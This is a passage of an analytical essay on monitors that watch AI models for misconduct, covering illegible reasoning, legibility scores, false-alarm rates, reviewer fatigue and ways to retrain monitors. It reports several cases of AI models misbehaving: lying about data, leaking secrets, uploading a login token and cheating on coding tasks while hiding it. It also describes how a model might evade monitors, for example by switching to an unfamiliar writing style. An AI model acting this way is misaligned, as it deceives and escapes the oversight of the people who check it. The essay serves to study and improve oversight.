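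A third possibility is that the odd text is a by-product that doesn't help the model reach its answer. One reasoning trace in the discussion repeats the same 14-word phrase 14 times, which would be a very inefficient way to compute anything. The researcher who worked on o3 agrees that the extreme repetition is probably useless and says it seems to come from later safety training. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research on open models in which 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had little effect on the answers to math questions. That makes it seem plausible that the odd text is useless, although the figure covers all steps, not just the strange ones.

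These explanations probably apply to different models, and even to different parts of the same text. In o3's case, some odd words may carry meaning while the loops do not. Even if strange wording is useful, it may not be necessary. Jose notes that illegible reasoning could help a model reach the right answer and still be worse than the readable reasoning it might have written.

### Does a legibility score measure the text or the reader?

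Researchers mean different things by "legible". A language model did the reading in each of these studies, but its task varied.

| Study | Reader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Jose | GPT-4o | Rate how hard the reasoning is to read |
| Sullivan and Koller | Three small models | Guess the answer from part of the reasoning |
| Emmons and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rate whether the user could follow the reasoning |
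| *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* | A weaker model | Finish the task from part of the reasoning |

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility, where 0 is unintelligible and 4 is easy to follow. They also score coverage from 0 to 4, based on whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They score only responses that correctly answer difficult questions, so that they don't mistake a model's confusion for illegibility.

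Reasoning in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility. In one example from the grader's instructions, a question in English about the long side of a right triangle is followed by complete and correct reasoning in German, which gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility. The same reasoning would have got 4 for both if the question had been in German. The difference must come from the assumed reader, who speaks the language of the prompt and has no translation tool.

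Emmons and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the user is usually the first person to check a model's reasoning, and that an unexpected change of language is worth flagging. They accept that the rule may not suit tasks such as translation. They also describe their measure as a lower bound, since an AI monitor may understand reasoning that a person can't. A monitor that can read German would have no trouble following the triangle example. If an operator treated a low legibility score as a sign of misconduct, every harmless piece of German reasoning about an English question would cause a false alarm.

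The score also penalizes some unusual English. In another example, the model describes swimming in a lake and seeing clouds shaped like the steps of the calculation. The grader is supposed to give this a 2 for legibility because it isn't clear that the model is doing mathematics. When testing the grader, the researchers made some texts less legible by adding increasingly flowery or nonsensical language. The score therefore partly measures how far a text departs from plain style, which is reasonable for judging readability but a poor basis for judging conduct.

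All five models they tested had average legibility between 97% and 100% of the maximum. R1 scored 99.2%, which fits the rerun much better than it fits Jose's original result. Counting only correct answers doesn't seem to explain R1's high score, because 18 of Targon's 60 least readable outputs led to answers that were at least partly correct. If R1 normally wrote unreadable reasoning, some of it should have remained.

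Changing the grader mattered little for most models. When the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading, Qwen3 235B's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. Emmons and colleagues reasonably call the results similar, but changing the grader more than doubled the model's shortfall from a perfect score. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post about attempts to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models, also warns of the limits of using language models to detect it.

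Some measures differ in how they score ordinary habits of reasoning. Emmons and colleagues don't penalize a model for writing at length or trying wrong approaches first, but *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats length, repetition and changes of direction as making reasoning less legible. A model that often writes "Wait" and starts again could therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other.

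### Flagging or passing what can't be read

A monitor that can't read a passage may flag it or pass it, depending on the monitor's instructions and training. A legibility score therefore doesn't predict which will happen.

Suppose a monitor can't read a share u of the reasoning, and flags a share p of that unreadable part whether or not it contains misconduct. If its hit and false-alarm rates on readable text are H₀ and F₀, its overall rates are

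H = (1 − u) × H₀ + u × p

F = (1 − u) × F₀ + u × p

The table uses invented rates for readable text of 80% hits and 1% false alarms.

| Reasoning | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| All readable | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10% unreadable, always passed | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| 10% unreadable, always flagged | 0.82 | 0.109 |

If the monitor passes unreadable text, the false-alarm rate falls slightly, so the choice looks harmless to an operator who watches only that rate. Flagging the text makes false alarms about 11 times as common and catches slightly more misconduct. The calculation assumes that misconduct is no more likely than harmless behavior to involve unreadable reasoning. If 30% of the reasoning behind misconduct were unreadable and the monitor passed all of it, the hit rate would fall to 0.56.

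There seem to be no published measurements of either error for misconduct monitors reading illegible reasoning. The nearest result comes from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which covers 85,000 chains of thought from 12 models. Reasoning from the best-performing models and from the most concise ones helped weaker models least. How much the reasoning helped a weaker model also predicted how well weak monitors could verify solutions in math and logic, though less so for factual questions. But checking a solution is a different task from spotting misconduct, and the better models' reasoning may be hard to use because it skips steps, not because its wording is odd.

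Models do sometimes misbehave while reasoning in strange prose. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, describes a passage in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data while writing about "synergy customizing illusions". But researchers evidently recognized what the model was doing, so the case doesn't show that a monitor would miss the misconduct.

Human readers may already need help understanding newer models' reasoning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) mention that OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning in a report on misbehaving agents. They presume it did so because readers would have found the originals illegible. An interpretation can help readers, but it can also make a vague passage sound more deliberate than it was.

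The evidence on other 2026 models is mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, reports that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop. The share is still very small, and a multilingual monitor could read most of those tokens.

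In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. As Davies and Bearman recount, the model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which would make it harder to monitor even if all the reasoning it did write were in plain English. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but described Argon's reasoning as still legible.

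## How many alarms are false when misconduct is rare?

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. The hit rate R and the false-alarm rate F don't settle this, because the answer also depends on the base rate π, the share of all cases that are real misconduct. Out of all cases, a share πR are misconduct that the monitor flags, and a share (1 − π)F are harmless cases that it flags. The share of alarms that are true, known as precision, is therefore

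precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The ratio of true alarms to false ones is simpler:

true alarms per false alarm = π / (1 − π) × R / F

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of misconduct and 1% of harmless behavior, so that R / F is 80. If half of all cases are misconduct, the monitor raises 80 true alarms for every false one. If one case in a thousand is misconduct, it raises about 12 false alarms for every true one.

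### An example with 100,000 sessions

In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 sessions contain misconduct, 5% of sessions are in an unfamiliar style, and misconduct is equally common in familiar and unfamiliar styles. The monitor catches 80% of misconduct in either style, but it flags 1% of harmless sessions in a familiar style and 10% of those in an unfamiliar one.

| Style | Harmless sessions | Misconduct | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
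|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94,905 | 95 | 949 | 76 | 7.4% |
| Unfamiliar | 4,995 | 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| All | 99,900 | 100 | 1,449 | 80 | 5.2% |

The monitor raises about 1,529 alarms, of which 80 are true. The 5% of sessions in an unfamiliar style produce 34% of the false alarms, and a reviewer would have to read about 126 alarms from those sessions to find one case of misconduct.

Style is the smaller part of the problem. If the monitor flagged only 1% of harmless sessions in both styles, there would be 999 false alarms instead of 1,449, and 93% of all alarms would still be false because misconduct is rare.

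The operator could instead raise the threshold until the overall false-alarm rate is back at 1%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the hit rate would fall from 80% to about 75%. Nearly all of the additional misses would be in the familiar style, because most of the misconduct is in that style.

Some deployed monitors have lower false-alarm rates than this. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, classifiers approve or block the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's log of past misbehavior by its agents includes uploading an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for auto mode. At those rates, if one action in a thousand were dangerous, about one block in six would be correct. The paper's own tests used deliberately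 ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode did not monitor file edits.

### Why test sets make alarms look reliable

Researchers need many examples of misconduct to measure a hit rate, so they fill their test sets with it. This makes precision, the share of alarms that are correct, look much higher than it would be in use, but it doesn't distort the hit rate or the false-alarm rate.

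In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing its task but reports no error. Their detector combined three signals: how far the agent's activations were from those in successful runs, how far its text was from the text in those runs, and whether a tool had returned an error. In the test set, 144 of 165 runs (87%) failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have had a precision of 0.87. They then used the formula to calculate their detector's precision at lower failure rates.

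| Share of runs that fail | Precision with 10% false alarms | Precision with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (the test set) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The test set also had only 21 successful runs. The precision of 0.98 corresponds to about 91 true alarms and two false ones, and the precision of 0.99 to about 83 and one. The false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare, but the estimate here depends on only one or two runs. The study is about failure rather than misconduct, but the arithmetic is the same.

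*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. It rejects the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the hit rate, because F1 also depends on how much misconduct the test set contains.

### Audits of agent alarms

Two papers from October 2026 counted how many of a monitor's alarms were false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined alarms about AI agents' runs in four dataset-monitor pairs.

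| Dataset | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 (53.6%) |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 (57.9%) |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG | 269 | 122 (45.4%) |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 (39.4%) |

Of the 510 alarms, 239 were raised on safe runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that developers often make monitors overly sensitive so that they don't miss unsafe behavior, for example by choosing a low threshold or criteria that also cover borderline cases.

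The monitors' own scores were almost no help in separating true alarms from false ones. On average, a random false alarm had a lower risk score than a random true one only 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers took the fifth of the alarms with the lowest risk scores in each pairing, 50 of those 104 alarms were false. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 49. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed true alarms almost as fast as false ones. (Yan and colleagues had more success with a separate model that they trained to sort the alarms.)

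On a larger dataset, Agent-SafetyBench, only 638 of 4,054 alarms were false, or 16%. But the dataset contains so much unsafe behavior that this low share doesn't show the monitors would do well in practice. One of the two monitors, AgentDoG, raised 2,214 true alarms and 213 false ones. If the researchers ran each of the dataset's 1,400 test cases three times, more than half of the 4,200 runs were unsafe and at most 1,986 were safe. In that case, AgentDoG flagged at least 10.7% of the safe runs. At that false-alarm rate, if 1% of runs were unsafe, fewer than one alarm in ten would be true, even for a monitor that caught every unsafe run.

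The second paper, *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), tested an activation probe on an AI agent whose operator had told it never to share a particular secret, such as an access token. Another agent repeatedly asked for the secret, and the probe scored each of the first agent's steps just before that agent wrote anything. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of the steps in runs where the agent never gave in. Of all the steps it flagged, 24% were real leaks.

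About 2% of the scored steps in this test were leaks, and the formula gives the same 24% at that base rate. Few agents in ordinary use would face such persistent pressure. If one step in 10,000 were a leak, only about one flag in 700 would mark a real leak.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the operator responds. Sending a single step to a reviewer takes little effort, but stopping the agent ends the whole run. Runs in which the agent refused typically had 23 scored steps, and 59% of them had at least one false alarm. Raghav also tried a much stricter threshold. Only about one in twenty of the runs with a refusal then had a false alarm, but the probe caught just 26% of the runs with a leak.

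### Thresholds that go stale

These calculations assume that the false-alarm rate stays where the operator set it, but the rate may shift when a new model version or setting changes how an agent writes.

Naagarajan and Streif tested such a change on an agent that handled airline bookings. They built their reference from successful runs in which the agent always chose its most probable next token. Then they raised the agent's temperature to 0.7 and generated 150 new runs. They compared how often the activation-based part of the detector scored a random failed run above a random successful one.

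| Agent's runs | Reference | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 81.8% |
| Higher temperature | Original (stale) | 79.3% |
| Higher temperature | Rebuilt from new runs | 81.4% |

The stale reference made the ranking slightly worse, and rebuilding the reference recovered most of the loss. The difference is small enough to be noise, since results for the three batches of new runs had a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

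The test also doesn't show what would happen to false alarms, because it measured ranking and not the alarm rate at a fixed threshold. It has some bearing on style because changing the temperature affects an agent's wording, but that change also affects what the agent decides to do.

The agent served a simulated customer played by another language model, and changing that model had a much larger effect on the part of the detector that reads text. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model, the share of pairs that the text signal ranked correctly fell from 80.5% to 54.7%, while the activation signal improved slightly. The text signal used only the agent's own words, so the new customer must have affected it by changing how the agent replied or which runs succeeded. A stale reference can't explain the drop, because each set of runs had its own. The result suggests that a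 text monitor tested with one kind of user may do much worse with another.

A threshold can also be wrong from the start. Raghav set one using the runs that trained the probe, aiming for a false alarm in about 5% of refusing runs. On new runs, the false alarm rate was 29%. A probe usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so an operator needs to set the threshold on harmless runs that were not used in training.

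### When harmless cases get the top score

Raising a monitor's threshold cannot prevent false alarms on harmless cases that get the top score. Pramod and colleagues point out that the share of harmless cases with that score is the lowest false-alarm rate any usable threshold can achieve. Suppose a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives 30% of harmless cases a 10. Even the strictest usable threshold, which flags only scores of 10, has a false-alarm rate of 30%.

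Some of their monitors had very high minimum false-alarm rates. In one set of tests, an attacker hid an instruction in a tool's output. In the harmless version, the agent ignored it and finished the user's task. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks in it could not get below 63% false alarms. Another could not get below 86% because it saw only messages from the user and the tools, which didn't show whether the agent had obeyed. When the researchers had the first monitor judge the agent's actions instead, it caught 99.7% of the attacks with at most 10% false alarms.

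These floors would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where few conversations contain a hidden attack. They also come from the text's content rather than its style, but an unfamiliar style could create a floor in the same way. In the example with 100,000 sessions, if the false alarms on unfamiliar text all had the top score, the overall rate could not fall below about 0.5%, however high the operator set the threshold.

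Finer scores can remove the floor without making the monitor useful. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that each of 660 runs had failed. It gave 640 of them a score of 100, including all 64 successful runs, so its floor was 100%. They then used the probability the model assigned to a "failed" verdict, which took 642 different values. This removed the floor, but the model ranked only 43% of pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

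### Were the false alarms unusual in style?

None of these audits checked whether unfamiliar style caused the false alarms. Yan and colleagues broke down the alarms on Agent-SafetyBench by type of risk. Just over half of the false alarms (329 of 638) concerned unsafe information or misinformation, where the harm lies in what the agent says. The agent's wording might affect these alarms more than those about property loss or faulty code, but so might disagreement about which statements are harmful.

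The other papers tested different causes. Raghav found that the probe flagged nearly every disclosure made right after the agent had read the secret, even when the operator allowed sharing. The probe therefore seems to detect disclosure more than rule-breaking. False alarms also clustered in certain runs more than chance would predict. The cause could be the agent's manner, which tends to persist throughout a run, or the agent's situation.

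Pramod and colleagues took conversations in which an agent had carried out a harmful request and changed the ending so that the agent refused. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals at thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms. This is nearly the reverse of a style test, because it changes the agent's conduct but keeps most of the text the same. The result suggests that monitors react partly to how harmful a conversation sounds.

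Auditors could test whether style contributes to false alarms by comparing how often unfamiliar styles appear in false alarms and in harmless runs that raised no alarm. If 5% of harmless runs were in an unfamiliar style and style made no difference, about 12 of the 239 false alarms that Yan and colleagues found in their four pairings would be in that style. If style mattered as much as in the invented example, about 82 would be. Even a large difference wouldn't prove that style was the cause, since people who write differently may also give agents different tasks.

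### Tired reviewers

The calculations so far count a true alarm as a success, but someone still has to recognize it as true. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and this kind of review can become habitual. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

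Better evidence comes from a test by Anthropic that the software company Hyrax describes on its blog. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

At those rates, reviewers would recognize about 14 of the 80 true alarms in the invented example when fresh and 4 when tired. Trained reviewers who know that a monitor has flagged a session would probably do better than people approving requests in the middle of their own work, but they would also see 18 false alarms for every true one.

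Alarm fatigue could be worse for unfamiliar styles. A reviewer who finds that more than 99% of alarms on a certain dialect are false may start dismissing them unread and so miss the few that are real. Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and uphold a false alarm because the text seems strange to them too, just as people often judge that a speaker is lying because the speaker seems strange.

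## Which corrections reduce the error, and what do they cost?

Few researchers have tested a correction on unfamiliar style. A short briefing on foreign manners seems to help people. The closest result for language models is from Alloula and colleagues, who found that explaining new slang made safety verdicts more accurate. Researchers developed most other corrections for related problems, such as indirect requests or incomplete reasoning, so we can only infer that they would help with unfamiliar style.

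### Briefing the observer

Castillo and Mallard (2011), in *Preventing Cross-Cultural Bias in Deception Judgments*, randomly divided 69 Australian students into three groups. One group received no information about cultural differences in behavior, one received general information, and one learned about specific cultural norms. All three groups then judged the credibility of people in 10 video clips, five showing behavior that fit the norms and five showing behavior that didn't. The results suggested that observers can be biased against foreign manners, but the right information may prevent this bias.

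The result is promising but tentative because each group had only about 23 students, and Castillo and Mallard called for more research. A briefing could also make observers lenient toward anyone with a foreign manner, including liars, so researchers would have to check that briefed observers still catch as many lies.

A briefing has to cover both how people from different cultures normally behave and how their signs of lying differ. Castillo (2015), in *The Detection of Deception in Cross-Cultural Contexts*, describes how Colombians and Australians behaved when questioned about a mock computer crime. Whether or not they were lying, the Colombians smiled and nodded less than the Australians, looked away more and paused more often. These cultural differences were much larger than any difference between liars and truth-tellers. Knowing about them could stop an observer from treating a Colombian's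 pauses as a sign of guilt, but it wouldn't help the observer find the liars. Castillo also discusses a 1990 study in which Jordanians said "um" and "er" more when lying, but Americans did not.

A prompted monitor can be briefed by adding a note about the style to its instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that judges still favored English after being told to ignore language, but Alloula and colleagues found that explanations helped the models they tested. A note explaining what the unfamiliar expressions mean therefore seems more promising than an instruction to disregard style, although neither study tested a monitor for model misconduct.

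### Signs that work everywhere

Vrij and colleagues propose relying on signs of lying that hold across cultures. The amount of detail is one candidate, but liars can easily add details once they know investigators count them. In Hispanic, Russian and South Korean samples, truth-tellers also mentioned more complications than liars. They gave fewer stereotyped details, such as having visited "the famous cathedral", and fewer excuses for leaving things out.

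Doctoral research described by CREST supports adapting lie detection to each culture instead. When people answered unexpected questions, their cultural background affected their word choice more than lying did. The two proposals are compatible, because an investigator could look for the same sign in everyone but set a different cut-off for each group, as with the amount of detail in the experiment by Leal and colleagues.

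Vrij and colleagues doubt that fixed cut-offs can work even within a culture, because people and situations vary so much. They suggest comparing two accounts from the same speaker. An interviewer asks for an account, plays a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail, and asks for the account again. Truth-tellers add more complications the second time than liars do. This controls for a speaker's usual manner, but it doesn't establish how many added complications indicate honesty.

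An AI developer could try something similar by running the same agent on two versions of a task, only one of which allows cheating. The agent's style should be much the same in both, so a higher suspicion score on the version that allows cheating would be less likely to come from style. The method would require a second run and would only work for tasks the developer can recreate.

### A separate threshold for unfamiliar text

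If a monitor gives unfamiliar text higher scores, an operator could use a higher threshold for that text. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of misconduct in familiar text with 1% false alarms, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.17. At the same threshold, it flags 10% of harmless text in an unfamiliar style. The table shows what a higher threshold achieves for the unfamiliar text if d′ is still 3.17, and what it achieves if d′ has fallen to 2.12.

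| Unfamiliar text | Misconduct caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3.17, original threshold | 97% | 10% |
| d′ = 3.17, higher threshold | 80% | 1% |
| d′ = 2.12, original threshold | 80% | 10% |
| d′ = 2.12, higher threshold | 42% | 1% |

The higher threshold fully corrects a monitor that only gives unfamiliar style higher suspicion scores. But a monitor that is worse at distinguishing misconduct from harmless text in that style misses more than half of the misconduct at the higher threshold. As with the terse and reversed groups of speakers, testing only on harmless text doesn't reveal which problem a monitor has.

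In an extreme example from the human experiments, Castillo and colleagues found that Australian students suspected 58% of Colombians speaking English of lying, with the same rate for liars and truth-tellers. A stricter standard of proof that lowered the false accusation rate to 33% would also have lowered the share of liars caught to about 33%.

An operator could reduce the loss by adding a third verdict. Polygraph examiners can call a result inconclusive, and Vrij and colleagues suggest testing the same option for verbal lie detection. The monitor could raise an alarm for text that scores above the higher threshold and send text that scores between the two thresholds for a second check. With d′ at 2.12, this middle band would contain 38% of the misconduct and 9% of the harmless text. Whether this is practical depends on how much unfamiliar text there is and what resources the second check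 requires.

Setting the threshold also takes a lot of harmless text in the right style, and that much text is hardest to collect for rare styles. If 10 of 1,000 harmless texts score above the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If 1 of 100 does, the actual rate could be above 5%.

A separate threshold can also create a loophole if d′ has fallen. In the example, the monitor would catch 80% of misconduct in familiar text but only 42% in the unfamiliar style, so a model that switched to that style would be more likely to escape detection.

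### Equal treatment when base rates differ

Misconduct may be more common in one style than another. For instance, a model might write oddly mainly on hard tasks and also cheat more often on them. In that case, no choice of thresholds can make an imperfect monitor equally reliable for both styles in every respect.

This follows from a result in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerns COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a high-risk label is equally reliable for both, the groups must differ in false-alarm rates, miss rates or both. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a shorter version, gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants in the data.

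The reason is clear from the earlier formula for precision. Solving it for the false-alarm rate F gives

F = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × R

where π is the base rate and R is the hit rate. Suppose an operator wants 5% precision and 20% misses for both styles, and misconduct occurs in 0.1% of familiar text and 0.5% of unfamiliar text. The false-alarm rate must then be 1.5% for familiar text and 7.6% for unfamiliar text.

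The operator could instead set both false-alarm rates to 1.5% while keeping misses at 20%. Precision would then be 5% for familiar text and about 21% for unfamiliar text. The operator has to decide whether it matters more to have equal false-alarm rates, so that harmless text is equally likely to be flagged in either style, or equal precision, so that alarms are equally worth a reviewer's time.

If an audit finds that a monitor flags 7.6% of harmless text in one style and 1.5% in another, the monitor may be biased against the first style, but the gap could also come from equalizing precision across styles. Auditors need the base rate of misbehavior in each style to tell which.

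### Putting every style under both labels

A monitor learns a shortcut when a style appears mostly in one kind of training example. Suppose slang appears in 60% of the misconduct examples and 5% of the harmless ones. A classifier could learn that slang multiplies the odds of misconduct by 12 (0.60 / 0.05). Making slang equally common in both sets removes this shortcut, because slang alone no longer helps the classifier tell them apart. If slang really is more common in misconduct, though, matching the sets this way also removes a useful clue.

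Gupta and colleagues recommend checking that guilty and harmless examples don't differ in incidental features. They also recommend negative controls, such as sarcasm and honest mistakes for a deception probe. These controls reveal false alarms but reduce them only if developers use the results to change the monitor.

Karne tested matching by retraining Qwen3Guard, one of his four text classifiers, on 450 of the harmful requests in their indirect, direct and blunt versions. He then added harmless requests in the same three versions. In another variant, he also added 1,350 hard negatives, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

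The table gives averages over three training runs, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary chats. The first column of results covers indirect harmful requests that the protected model would answer, and the last covers 24 outside tests. I calculated d′ from the first two columns.

| Training | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | d′ | Caught in outside tests |
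|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 1.80 | 44% |
| Harmful requests in three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 3.00 | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 3.51 | 55% |
| The same plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 3.40 | 44% |

Training only on harmful versions taught the classifier to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding matched harmless versions removed most of these false alarms, and the classifier still caught 89% of the harmful requests. The d′ values suggest that it became better at separating harmful from harmless requests, although the two groups also differed in topic.

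Adding hard negatives, which are harmless examples that are difficult to classify, undid the gains on the outside tests. Most were indirect requests on sensitive subjects, and all were labeled safe. Attempts to persuade a model to do something harmful often use similar wording, and the share of them that the classifier caught fell from 36% to under 4%. Hard negatives can therefore teach a classifier a new shortcut, treating a style as a sign of safety, if that style doesn't also appear in the harmful examples.

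Matching on directness left some wording problems unsolved. The retrained classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing words like "kill", up from 0.4% before training. Karne reduced this to 4.8% by adding matched examples with such words and penalizing changes from the classifier's original scores on harmless text, but the classifier then caught fewer persuasion attempts.

These experiments are the best evidence that retraining can weaken a monitor's reliance on wording. But they were conducted in English and varied how openly users stated an aim. They didn't include an unfamiliar dialect or a model's reasoning. To get the same benefit for a dialect, a developer would need both harmless and harmful examples that sound natural in it.

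Training a monitor on one style may not help it with another, just as training on one kind of misconduct often doesn't help with other kinds. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to spot insecure code, and its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero. But it then missed 86% of the cases in which a model gamed a coding task, up from 49% before training. When trained on every category, it still missed 70% of the gaming cases.

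### Monitors that give evidence

A reviewer can check an alarm more quickly if the monitor quotes the passage that triggered it. But asking for quotations made three of four monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench flag more answers without making them better at distinguishing misbehavior from acceptable answers. If one answer in a thousand contained misbehavior, GPT-4o mini's published rates would give about 500 false alarms for each true one without quotations and 670 with them. For Qwen3-14B, the number would fall from about 560 to 450. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a few examples to the prompt. When this reduced misses, it often increased false alarms too.

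The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues went further and trained a monitor to give evidence. They had GPT-4o mini, which tended to flag too much, and GPT-5 nano, which tended to flag too little, write reports on the same pieces of reasoning. Each report named the kind of misbehavior, quoted evidence and explained the verdict. Where the two monitors disagreed, the researchers paired the correct report with the mistaken one. They used 7,352 such pairs to train a small Qwen model to prefer the correct reports.

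The researchers report that this monitor performed best on six of the eight kinds of misleading cue, but this is true on only two of the four sets of questions, counting a tie in each as best. On the other two sets, it performed best on four kinds and two kinds, respectively. Averaged over all four sets, the trained monitor beat the untrained version of the same model on only four kinds of cue, and its overall average was slightly lower (83.4 against 84.6). Training lowered its score most on the cue that offered unauthorized access to the answer, from 81.5 to 52.7 on graduate-level science questions.

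The score is also a poor guide because it combines the over-sensitivity and escape scores, which can't distinguish a good monitor from a random one. If a model switches to the cued answer 20% to 27% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 84 to 89. Models switched much more often when offered unauthorized access, so a monitor that had only become less likely to raise alarms would score worst there, as the trained one did. The study therefore doesn't show that preference training reduced false alarms without increasing misses.

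### Sorting the alarms afterward

Another option is to leave the monitor unchanged and train a second model to find its false alarms. Yan and colleagues did this with only 40 labeled runs for each pairing of dataset and monitor, all known to be safe and none of which had raised an alarm. They also used many alarms that were not labeled as true or false.

If every alarm were labeled unsafe, the model would learn to rank false alarms as unsafe too. The known safe runs are also unrepresentative, because the monitor passed them, and the model has to identify safe runs that the monitor flagged. Yan and colleagues therefore adjusted the safe examples to look more like runs near the monitor's alarm boundary, and trained the model less strongly to rank plausible false alarms as unsafe. They combined the rankings of three such models and refined the result using similarities between alarms.

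The table shows how many of the main test's 239 false alarms a reviewer would find by first checking the alarms ranked most likely to be false.

| Alarms reviewed | Random order | Monitor's own scores | Trained ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13 | 12 | 23 |
| 52 | 24 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 | 49 | 50 | 65 |

The ranking is useful for deciding what to review first, but using it to dismiss alarms automatically would be risky. Dismissing the top 104 would remove 27% of the false alarms and 14% of the true ones. In a larger dataset of 4,054 alarms, the top 5% contained 94 false alarms, about three times as many as expected by chance, but more than half of the alarms in that group were true. Yan and colleagues keep every alarm and change only the order of review.

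They didn't test whether the ranking helps with unfamiliar styles. If 5% of safe runs are in such a style, a random set of 40 safe runs would contain two of them on average, but about 13% of such sets would contain none. In those cases, the ranking might treat harmless runs in that style as unlike anything known to be safe. Choosing some of the 40 runs for their unusual style would be an easy precaution.

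### Training the model to be easier to monitor

Developers can also change the model that writes the text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded a model when its chain of thought made its answer easier to predict. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an answer. Apart from an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is

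log p(answer given its own chain of thought) − log (average p(answer given each chain of thought))

Suppose there are two chains of thought, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. If the answer's probability is 0.5 after both chains, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning doesn't help predict which answer will follow.

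The training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. A penalty limits how far the model can change the answers that follow a given chain of thought, which discourages it from developing a private code. The training uses no monitor. This matters because training a model's reasoning to satisfy a monitor can make that reasoning less informative to the monitor, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

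In one test, Anwar and colleagues started with a small coding model that often cheated on programming tasks without revealing it in its reasoning. A monitor then looked for the cheating by reading only that reasoning. The values of d′ are calculated from the average rates.

| Training | Cheating caught | Other solutions flagged | d′ | Solutions that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% | −0.30 | 86% |
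| Full method | 37.4% | 3.9% | 1.44 | 27% |
| Without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.95 | 11% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.12 | 64% |

Without the penalty, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised about five times as many false alarms. The full method gave the best separation, but it also changed the model's behavior instead of only making existing behavior visible. That change is welcome when cheating declines. The average chain of thought grew from 53 to 237 tokens, though results from rewarding length alone show that longer reasoning wasn't enough.

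Anwar and colleagues also tested text closer to the clipped notes that some reasoning models write. They trained a larger model to shorten its reasoning, which slightly lowered ratings of how complete and readable the reasoning was. On difficult science questions, the new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

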